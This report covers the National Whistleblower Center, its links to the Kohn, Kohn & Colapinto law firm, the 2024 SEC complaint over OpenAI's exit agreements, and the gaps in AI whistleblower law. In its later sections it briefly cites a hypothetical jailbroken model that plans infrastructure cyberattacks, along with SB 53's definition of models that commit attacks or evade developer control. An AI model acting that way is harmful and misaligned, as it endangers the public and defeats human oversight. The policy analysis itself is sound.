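# The National Whistleblower Center and the campaign for AI whistleblower protections

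## The National Whistleblower Center and its record before AI, 1988 to 2023

The National Whistleblower Center (NWC) is a small advocacy nonprofit in Washington, D.C. Three lawyers founded it in 1988, the same year they founded Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), a private law firm that represents whistleblowers and earns fees from their cases. One of the three, Stephen Kohn, is still chair of the nonprofit and a partner in the firm. In its first 35 years, NWC worked mostly on nuclear plants, federal agencies, banks and tax evasion. Since 2024 it has campaigned for a federal law to protect people who report dangers in the artificial intelligence industry. It argues partly from the fact that Congress has protected insiders in one industry after another, and NWC says it contributed to several of those laws. Some of that record is easy to verify, but some is hard to separate from the work of much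 larger coalitions.

### Protection and awards

A whistleblower is someone, usually an employee, who discloses what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking or serious mismanagement. US law can help whistleblowers in two ways. It can forbid employers from retaliating through dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting or other punishment, and give workers somewhere to bring a claim if an employer retaliates anyway. A report that qualifies for this protection is called a protected disclosure. The law can also offer a whistleblower award, which is a share of the money the government collects in a case that the person's information led to. One does not guarantee the other. Many workers have protection but no prospect of an award, and some people collect an award long after their careers are over.

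Congress has granted both piecemeal. By default, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). State law, judge-made doctrine, or one of the many federal laws that cover a single industry or subject may help. In 2010, one Labor Department program enforced the whistleblower provisions of 20 statutes, which together covered more than 200 million workers, according to PEER's *Labor Troubles at U.S. Labor Department* (2010). Each statute covers only its own kind of report, so a worker counted in the 200 million may have no protection for what they want to report. Government staff have separate rules. The Government Accountability Project, an older whistleblower group, describes one regime for federal civil servants, another for contractors and grantees, and a "patchwork" for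 intelligence workers.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders and a few related offenses, but it does not offer them financial awards. A worker who suffers retaliation complains first to the Department of Labor and can move the case to federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days.

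The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added financial rewards for whistleblowers. Someone who voluntarily gives original information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects if the penalties in the case exceed $1 million. The act also has its own ban on retaliation. Under the act, the SEC wrote Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

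### From a nuclear plant to Capitol Hill

NWC grew out of a dispute over a settlement signed by Joseph Macktal, an electrician who lost his job at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas after raising safety concerns. He had sued, and the settlement's nondisclosure agreement (NDA) barred him from taking those concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1988 he hired KKC to challenge the settlement. The Labor Department eventually held it void and let him revive his case, and the commission later prohibited such clauses across the nuclear industry.

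The firm litigated while the nonprofit campaigned. The National Whistleblower Center (NWC) says in its *Mission & History* that its founders wanted to educate the public about the plight of the Comanche Peak whistleblowers, and it counts the fight over the NDAs as the first high-impact case it supported. It also says that the SEC later relied on these precedents when it moved against restrictive NDAs in the rest of corporate America. This history matters to NWC's AI work because the 2024 complaint about OpenAI centers on a similar kind of contract.

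The National Whistleblower Center (NWC) divides its present work into legal assistance, policy advocacy and public education on its *About Us* page. Its legal assistance is mostly training, guides and help in finding a lawyer. Its advocacy is lobbying, backed by letter-writing campaigns among supporters. In October 2026 its home page listed six campaigns for immediate action. Two concerned protection from retaliation, one for AI workers and one for federal employees. The other four concerned the False Claims Act and the SEC, tax and money-laundering whistleblower programs, all of which pay awards.

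Kohn is the public face of both organizations. He worked at the Government Accountability Project before 1988, and in 1985 he published a litigation manual that the National Whistleblower Center's page *Stephen M. Kohn* describes as the first legal treatise on whistleblowing. His eighth book on the subject, *Rules for Whistleblowers*, came out in 2023. He chairs NWC without pay. He represents the whistleblower in the Danske Bank money-laundering case, which involved some $230 billion. His best-known client is the banker Bradley Birkenfeld.

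### How an award works: the Birkenfeld case

Birkenfeld, an American, worked for the Swiss bank UBS and told US authorities how the bank helped American clients hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A 2006 law directs the IRS to pay between 15 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases to the person whose information led to the collection. The whistleblower files a claim rather than a lawsuit, the government pursues the tax, and the IRS sets the percentage after it collects the money.

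UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle with the US government. In September 2012 the IRS awarded Birkenfeld $104 million, its largest award up to that time. The award was less than 15 percent of the settlement because the percentage did not apply to the large part of the payment that was surrendered profit rather than tax.

Birkenfeld had been to federal prison by the time he received the award. He had pleaded guilty in 2008 to conspiracy for his part in the scheme, and the law under which he was paid did not protect him from prosecution.

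The Birkenfeld case also shows how the two organizations' records overlap. KKC represented Birkenfeld, and NWC lists its advocacy for him among its achievements. The biography of Kohn on NWC's site credits him with winning the first $100 million whistleblower award.

### What NWC says it got through Congress

NWC describes its role in legislation differently in different places. It says it was "instrumental" in the enactment of Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act, and elsewhere that it helped add key protections to them. Kohn's biography makes the strongest claim, that he helped draft Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. The claims differ in substance, since a group can lobby hard for a bill without drafting any of it.

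NWC offers no drafts, testimony or committee reports to support its claims about Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. InfluenceWatch's *National Whistleblower Center (NWC)*, a profile on a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, also credits NWC with involvement in all three laws, but its footnote cites NWC's own About Us page, so it isn't independent confirmation. NWC quite plausibly had some role, because Kohn had been litigating and writing in this small field since the 1980s, but the drafting claim needs better evidence than a biography on the group's own website. NWC also makes a narrower claim that it proposed key regulations for the Dodd-Frank award program, which the SEC then approved.

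Outsiders left a much fuller record of the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act, and that record is more awkward for NWC. The act strengthened rights that a 1989 law had given federal employees and the courts had then narrowed. NWC did belong to the reform effort. In testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the Government Accountability Project named NWC and itself as whistleblower support groups pressing for change, and said that over 100 citizen organizations had joined the effort since 2000.

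Then NWC broke with most of its allies. In 2009 it resigned from the steering committee of the main coalition, and in December 2010 it opposed the Senate's version of the bill, S. 372. Kohn set out his reasons in a long reply to whistleblowers who had written to complain, which appeared as Whistleblower Network News' *NWC Responds to Letter from Whistleblowers* (2010). He objected above all to two provisions that he thought took away existing rights:

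- A federal appeals court had ruled, in a case called Drake, that employees could report any violation of law without having to show that it was a serious one. Kohn argued that S. 372 would reverse that ruling.
- The bill would have let the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, throw out cases by summary judgment, that is, without a hearing.

The bill's supporters thought he was trading large gains for small points. They said the first loophole would have applied only to facts that no case had presented since 1994, and that the board already had something close to summary judgment. POGO's *98 Groups Urge House to Pass S. 372 Now to Protect Whistleblowers* suggests how outnumbered NWC was, though NWC was not quite alone. Common Dreams (2010) carried a statement from Bunny Greenhouse, a whistleblower and former Army Corps of Engineers contracting official,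 who "wholeheartedly" agreed with NWC that the House should remove the "poison pills".

Kohn expected S. 372 to become law if it could get floor time. It was not enacted before that Congress ended, but a successor passed in November 2012. The National Taxpayers Union's *Nation's Oldest Taxpayer Group Cheers as Bipartisan Whistleblower-Protection Legislation Clears Congress* credited the successor's passage to "one of the longest and broadest coalition efforts ever undertaken in Washington".

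It would be fairer to describe NWC as one member of a large coalition, and for a while its leading dissenter, than as "instrumental". It helped build the pressure for reform, and Kohn wrote that negotiators had fixed five of the twelve problems he had identified in the earlier bill. But NWC also fought the version that nearly everyone else wanted in 2010. If its resistance improved the law, it may also have contributed to the two-year delay, although Kohn wrote that NWC was not strong enough to block the bill.

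National Whistleblower Day is easier to confirm. Every year from 2013 to 2023, the Senate agreed by unanimous consent to a resolution marking the day on July 30. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, led the effort. On that date in 1778, the Continental Congress passed a resolution supporting sailors who had reported their commander's misconduct. Kohn retold their story in a 2011 *New York Times* op-ed, two years before the first Senate resolution, which is consistent with NWC's claim to have started the observance.

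Each resolution for National Whistleblower Appreciation Day covers a single year and gives no one any legal rights, so "establishing" the day, as NWC calls it, is more modest than it sounds. Federal inspectors general still observe the day, as CIGIE's *Federal Inspector General Community Recognizes National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026) shows. NWC hosts an annual event for it, which drew almost 200 participants in 2023, according to InfluenceWatch. The day also gave NWC a standing reason to work with Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA) in 2025.

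### Who runs NWC and who pays for it

The National Whistleblower Center's *NWC Team* listed eight directors in 2026. Several are former whistleblowers, including Frederic Whitehurst and Jane Turner, who both worked for the FBI. The center's three founders, chairman Stephen Kohn, president Michael Kohn and general counsel David Colapinto, are also listed among the leading attorneys of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), as is chief financial officer Mary Jane Wilmoth. The list includes no executive director. Siri Nelson, who took that job in June 2021, had joined KKC in 2020.

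NWC is small for an organization with such large legislative ambitions. In 2024 it had revenue of $439,947 and expenses of $479,716, and it ended the year with $69,124 more in liabilities than assets, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *National Whistleblower Center*. Its revenue had peaked at almost $1.2 million in 2020 and then fell sharply. The Kohns and Colapinto draw no salary from NWC.

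One donor has filled much of the gap. Grantable's *National Whistleblower Center*, which compiles grants from IRS records, puts the Whistleblower Legal Defense Foundation far ahead of every other grantmaker, with $1,200,300 over five years. Set against NWC's revenue, its grants look like this:

| Year | NWC revenue | Grant from the foundation | Grant as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,173,389 | $225,000 | 19% |
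| 2021 | $882,505 | $250,000 | 28% |
| 2022 | $139,268 | $70,000 | 50% |
| 2023 | $424,914 | $300,000 | 71% |
| 2024 | $439,947 | $355,300 | 81% |

ProPublica's *Whistleblower Legal Defense Foundation* shows that the foundation's only officers are Stephen Kohn, Michael Kohn and David Colapinto. They take no pay there either. The foundation has received nearly all its contributions in three years: $510,000 in 2013, about $2.9 million in 2018 and $200,000 in 2023. By the time the AI campaign began, NWC depended on a foundation controlled by its founders for most of its income. The foundation has also paid for Whistleblower Network News, the site that published Kohn's 2010 letter and now covers the AIWPA campaign. GrantExec's *The Whistleblower Legal Defense Foundation* records a $40,000 grant for that purpose.

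### The nonprofit and the law firm

KKC makes money when whistleblowers win awards or retaliation cases. NWC lobbies for laws that create more awards and make more cases winnable. Largely the same people run both, which raises concern about a conflict of interest. A 5 percent fee on an award the size of Birkenfeld's would bring the firm more than ten times NWC's 2024 revenue.

The boundary between the two has been an issue before. In January 2013 NWC's former advocacy director filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that polices unfair labor practices. She had lost her job in 2012 after trying to organize a union, and had turned down a severance package because it included a confidentiality clause. NLRB's *National Whistleblower Center, National Whistleblower Legal Defense & Education Fund* lists NWC, its sister legal fund and KKC as "a joint employer".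 The board's lawyers first dismissed the charge, then reversed that decision and issued a complaint in November 2014. The parties settled, and the docket shows no ruling on whether the three were joint employers.

NWC also reported conflict-of-interest transactions in its tax filings for every year from 2015 to 2021. Charities must disclose dealings with their own insiders, so these disclosures are not evidence of wrongdoing.

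The AI campaign shows the same closeness. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* and the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* share whole sentences almost word for word. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same sentences also appear in Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, a post on a university technology-policy blog, and it is unclear from the overlap who wrote them first. Whistleblower Network News' *NWC Supporters Directory* also lists KKC among the law firms that make significant unpaid contributions to NWC's work.

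Kohn answered a version of the charge in his 2010 letter, writing that his critics had "essentially accused us of being greedy lawyers". He wrote that very few lawyers would take federal employees' cases at a price the employees could afford unless the law was strong, so the lawyers' interest in a strong law "mirrors yours". He added that six of NWC's 13 board members at the time were former federal whistleblowers.

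This is a good answer for retaliation law, since a right is not worth much if no lawyer will take it to court. It works less well for awards, where a bigger percentage benefits both the lawyer and the client but may not benefit the public, whose money it is. The AIWPA raises less concern on this point because, by KKC's own account, it has no award program. The firm's direct financial interest would lie mainly in retaliation cases, where an employer that loses must pay the whistleblower's legal fees.

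## The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements

In 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that their contracts illegally discouraged them from going to the government. KKC represented them, not NWC, although the same lawyers run both organizations. The dispute closely resembled the one over Joseph Macktal's settlement 36 years earlier.

### The exit agreements

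On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement for departing employees contained an NDA and a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticize the company. According to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied to his blog, the ban on criticism lasted for life, and a former employee could break the agreement just by acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox thought this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

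Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused anyway. TIME valued the equity at stake when he left at about $2 million. He still couldn't discuss everything, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, but he remained free to criticize the company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. In a post that appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he accepted that the threat should never have been in the paperwork, but said he "did not know this was happening". Vox then obtained hundreds of leaked documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed some that contained the equity terms. The signatures make his account harder to accept, though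 they don't prove that he had read the terms closely. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to its competitor Anthropic, declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It was also dropping the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and releasing most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were those with mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

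Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo among them, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

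- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
- They would support open criticism, including in public, so long as it did not expose trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

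### The complaint and the leaked letter

By the end of June, KKC had filed a formal complaint with the SEC. Kohn wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that one or more whistleblowers had contacted the firm about the legality of OpenAI's NDAs. The complaint sought an investigation of the NDAs and of any misconduct they might have kept employees from disclosing. On July 1, Kohn followed up with a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC chair.

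The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) revealed the letter on July 13. The newspaper got it from a congressional source, according to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the same day that links to the full letter. Senator Chuck Grassley's office also shared a copy with the Associated Press. The office said that legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. KKC kept the complaint itself and the identity of its client or clients confidential, so outsiders can read Kohn's argument but not the full evidence for it.

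### How the rule reaches a private company

The complaint depends on Rule 21F-17(a), which appears in the eCFR under the title *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule prohibits "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. The rule makes an exception for certain information covered by a lawyer's relationship with a client.

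OpenAI had no publicly traded stock in 2024, but the rule doesn't mention public companies, or even employers. Bishop observed in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule "seemingly could apply to anyone". Private companies also sell securities when they raise money from investors, so their employees can have securities violations to report.

The SEC had already applied the rule this way in September 2023, when it announced a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, over its separation agreements (SEC, 2023). The case concerned only 22 former employees and, according to KKC's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, was the first such case against a private company that was not a broker or investment adviser.

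### The four alleged violations

Kohn's letter alleged four violations and cited earlier SEC orders for each.

Kohn's first complaint was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. An accusation of fraud is disparaging, so an employee who read the clauses literally could conclude that they covered reports to the government. Kohn cited the SEC's 2022 order against the security company Brink's. Some press coverage made this charge sound broader than it was. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarized the letter as alleging that the agreements prohibited communication with the SEC about violations, whereas Kohn's complaint here was about a missing exception.

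He also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. A worker who has to ask permission can't report anonymously, and the employer learns of the report before the regulator does. Kohn again cited Brink's, along with the building-products distributor BlueLinx and the brokerage Guggenheim Securities. The most important precedent was the case against KBR, a Houston engineering firm, which the SEC (2015) described as its first enforcement action over restrictive language in confidentiality agreements. KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement that barred them from discussing their interviews without clearance from its law department. Witnesses who broke this rule could lose their jobs, according to the part of the order that NYU quotes.

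KKC takes credit for bringing the 2015 case against KBR. Kohn used the case to argue that OpenAI's changes in May 2024 would not excuse its earlier agreements. The SEC had sanctioned KBR even though the company wrote its form before the Dodd-Frank Act existed and agreed to correct the wording and contact people who had signed.

The third allegation was that employees had to keep the agreements secret. Such a clause hides the evidence if the contract breaks the law. For this allegation, Kohn cited his largest precedent. J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $18 million in January 2024, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). From 2020 to 2023, it had regularly asked retail clients to sign confidential releases when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. According to Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower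 Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024), the SEC found that the releases prohibited clients from "affirmatively reporting" to its staff. The brokerage had told the industry's self-regulator about several of the disputes, but the SEC did not think this cured the problem. The signers were customers rather than employees, so the case is less similar to OpenAI's, although the rule protects any "individual".

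Finally, Kohn alleged that OpenAI made employees waive compensation that Congress had intended for whistleblowers. Such a waiver lets people report but takes away their chance of an award. He again cited the 2016 order against BlueLinx as a precedent, along with orders against Health Net, BlackRock, HomeStreet and Gaia. Monolith's agreements contained the same kind of waiver.

Vox's reporting supports the allegations about criticism and secrecy. For the consent requirement and the award waivers, the public has to rely mostly on Kohn's account of documents he gave the SEC. If he described them accurately, the case looks strong by the agency's past standards. But the settlements Kohn called "SEC precedent" carry less weight than court rulings, and the findings in such orders are usually worded to bind no one else. A company willing to litigate could ask a judge to read the rule more narrowly.

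### What KKC asked for and how OpenAI answered

KKC's press release lists four remedies that Kohn requested from the SEC:

- Make OpenAI produce every contract containing an NDA for inspection.
- Make it notify all past and current employees of the violations and of their right to report to the SEC.
- Fine it for all the improper agreements.
- Direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" that its past actions had created.

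Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) attributes a broader set of requests to KKC, including awards for whistleblowers who report illegal NDAs. The prospect of an award gave the firm's clients, and potentially the firm, a financial stake in a large fine. A penalty as large as J.P. Morgan's would support an award of $1.8 million to $5.4 million.

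In response, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said in July that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The Press Herald (2024) reported that another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national or local government agency, and that the company had updated its documents. Neither statement addressed the alleged award waivers.

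On July 22, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other provisions that could penalize employees who raised concerns. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) quotes Kohn as saying that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on July 31 and promised not to enforce the agreements, again except where they were mutual, according to NDTV. The senators had also given the example of penalizing employees by keeping them out of the private sales where they could turn their equity into cash. On that point, OpenAI only repeated that it had never canceled vested equity and would not.

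Grassley wrote to Altman the next day. His staff had asked OpenAI for records on July 19 and July 29, and had not received them. Grassley (2024) set a deadline of August 15 for three questions:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had it received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it allowed each disclosure?
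3. How many SEC investigations had it been subject to since 2023, and on what basis and with what outcome?

The second question was the most useful for testing KKC's case. If employees had asked for permission, the alleged consent requirement was affecting real reports, and if OpenAI had refused any of their requests, the violation would be hard to dispute. An answer to the third question might have shown whether the SEC had taken up the complaint.

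Altman wrote on X the same day that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with provisions that let it cancel vested equity. He said OpenAI had never used those provisions. That answers part of the first question. Neither OpenAI nor Grassley appears to have published an answer to the other two. On August 8 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, also asked Altman about the employee handbook and the company's internal hotline for concerns, among other things, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

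### What the SEC did

As of December 2026, the SEC has not made public any order, charge or settlement over OpenAI's agreements, and there is no public sign that it has closed the matter. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint and decided not to act, or it may still be looking.

A public case has probably become less likely, though, because the SEC has brought far fewer cases under Rule 21F-17 since Gensler left in January 2025. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) concluded that the agency had "de-emphasized" enforcement of the rule. Whistleblower awards also fell, to $60 million in fiscal year 2025, which the law firm called a steep decline.

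The next settlement under the rule, with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, came in May 2026. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) described it as the first since January 2025 and the first under the new chair, Paul Atkins. About 148 departing employees had signed separation agreements that let them take part in government investigations but waived any award. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement, compared with more than $10,000 per agreement for Monolith. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) also described the penalty as significantly lower than many earlier ones.

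Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) reads the case differently, arguing that the SEC is pursuing fewer cases overall but continues "to over-enforce" the basic rules of its whistleblower program. One settlement in about 16 months is weak evidence of that. Freshfields is right, though, that the legal standard has not softened. In *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC found that the company had broken the rule, even though the agency said it knew of no case in which the company had enforced the waiver or an employee had declined to report because of it. Foot Locker had also begun phasing out the clause before SEC staff contacted it.

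This helps KKC's legal argument, since OpenAI has also said that it never used its power to cancel equity and has since dropped the terms. It gives much less support to the idea that a penalty would deter OpenAI. At $1,000 per agreement, the penalty would exceed the $1 million required for an SEC award only if OpenAI had used more than 1,000 unlawful agreements. A fine of that size would mean little to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

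### Securities violations and safety warnings

Even a complete victory for KKC would have left most safety warnings outside the rule, because they don't concern securities violations. Suppose an OpenAI employee believes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The employee may have a securities violation to report if the company has told investors that it tested for this danger and found none, and the employee knows that to be false. If the company has made no misleading statement, the rule gives the employee no right to warn the SEC, however great the danger. In either case, the rule doesn't cover a warning to a newspaper or to the company's board.

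Kohn's public advice blurs this distinction. According to Whistleblower Network News, he recommended an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, as the safest way to report AI safety concerns. That is sensible for someone whose concern also involves deceived investors. For others, the safest option depends on other laws and on whether Congress passes the AIWPA, which would also ban contractual waivers. Before the SEC complaint became public, Hilton and colleagues had written that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

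## The argument that AI workers lack legal protection, 2024 to 2026

The complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter, that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal conduct, is now the core of NWC's case for a new statute. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article that NWC sent to its supporters, gives the organization's current version, which runs roughly like this:

1. Federal law ties most whistleblower protection to a particular industry or a particular kind of misconduct.
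2. No federal statute of this kind covers AI.
3. Some of the most serious dangers from AI may break no law, because they can appear before legislators have prohibited anything.
4. So a worker who reports such a danger may have no remedy if the company fires them.

Smulison contrasts AI workers with those in nuclear energy and aviation, who have clear statutory protection. The comparison is natural for a group that began with a nuclear whistleblower, but it supports only the first two premises. The aviation statute protects people who report violations of federal aviation safety law, and the nuclear statute also largely covers reports of alleged violations. These industries have so many safety rules that almost any serious danger involves a violation. The same wording would protect AI workers much less, because their industry has few such rules.

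*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a post for LawAI, gives better precedents. The law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger and railroad workers who report hazardous safety or security conditions, even if they don't identify a legal violation.

### An employee, a dangerous model and a false statement

Bullock and Arnold also describe a hypothetical case in which an AI company trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine internal evaluation then finds that, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company, in a hurry to release the model, adds safeguards that employees think are easy to circumvent and misrepresents the test results in public. An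 employee who knows the real results reports them in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires the employee.

In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any legal recourse. The answer has changed since then, at least in California. It also depends on whether the employee reported the danger or the lie about it, because most of the relevant laws treat the two very differently.

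### What federal law offers

Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, which in practice mostly means listed companies and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. Protection therefore varied across the industry. In 2024 a US employee of Google DeepMind, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet, could use the act, while an employee of OpenAI generally could not. The act also forbids contractors of listed companies to retaliate, so a lawyer might try to apply it to a private AI company that works as one, but this argument is not reliable.

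The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of covered companies only when they report certain kinds of misconduct. The Labor Department's copy of the text, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, lists these as mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, and violations of federal law on shareholder fraud. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that one of these occurred, and may report it to any federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor.

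If the hypothetical company were listed, the misrepresented tests could qualify, since investors may have relied on them, but the danger by itself would not. An employee who won would get their job back, with back pay, interest and legal costs. The company could not enforce a contract that waived these rights or sent the dispute to arbitration. But the employee would have only 180 days to file a complaint.

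Dodd-Frank's separate ban on retaliation also covers private employers, but it protects only employees who have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Supreme Court unanimously held in February 2018 that the ban did not protect Paul Somers, who had reported his concerns only within the company. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that courts must follow the act's own definition of a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC, according to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Finds Dodd-Frank Does Not Protect Internal Whistleblowers*. National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees who report internally.

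Under the decision, the hypothetical employee would qualify for Dodd-Frank protection only by reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC before the company retaliated. Someone worried about attacks on infrastructure would more naturally call the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency, and Dodd-Frank would not protect them if they told only those agencies. A well-advised employee might also go to the SEC, but most people with an urgent safety concern would not think of it.

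### California before and after SB 53

Bullock and Arnold call California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for workers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, applies to both private and listed employers. It protects an employee who tells a government agency or a superior about something they have reasonable cause to believe breaks the law. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) reproduces the text.

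The statute does not cover a danger that breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold considered the legality of the company's conduct in their example "highly uncertain", and so doubted that the statute would help. That seems right about the danger itself, but a little pessimistic about the company's lie to the public about its product's safety tests. The lie looks a lot like a deceptive business practice, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, not a proven violation. Debevoise, which advises companies, warned in March 2026 that people fired after raising concerns about inadequate AI safeguards might sue under this statute or its New York counterpart.

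California then made the employee's position stronger with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have begun to. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains two bans on false statements that bear directly on the example:

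- A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own published safety framework.

Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company lie that violates either ban breaks a specific law, so any employee in California can report it under the general statute. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for staff who don't qualify for its own whistleblower terms. The combination of the bans and the general statute gets less attention than those terms, but it probably protects more people.

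### Who can use SB 53's own whistleblower terms

SB 53 goes further by letting a small group of workers report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting.

The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

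- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The hypothetical model probably fails this test for two reasons. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold, although an attack that crippled hospitals or a power grid could injure more than 50 people. The attacks also seem to need a human to jailbreak and direct the model, and the test covers expert help to a human attacker with a biological weapon but not with a cyberattack. The employee would do better to report that the company had lied about following its safety framework, since the ban on such lies has no casualty or damage threshold.

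SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator who ran the cyberattack test almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who read the results in a shared document may not, and a contractor isn't an employee. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The law does let safety staff report dangers that break no law, so "illusion" is too strong, but these staff are a small part of an AI company's workforce, and outsiders can't easily tell who belongs to the group.

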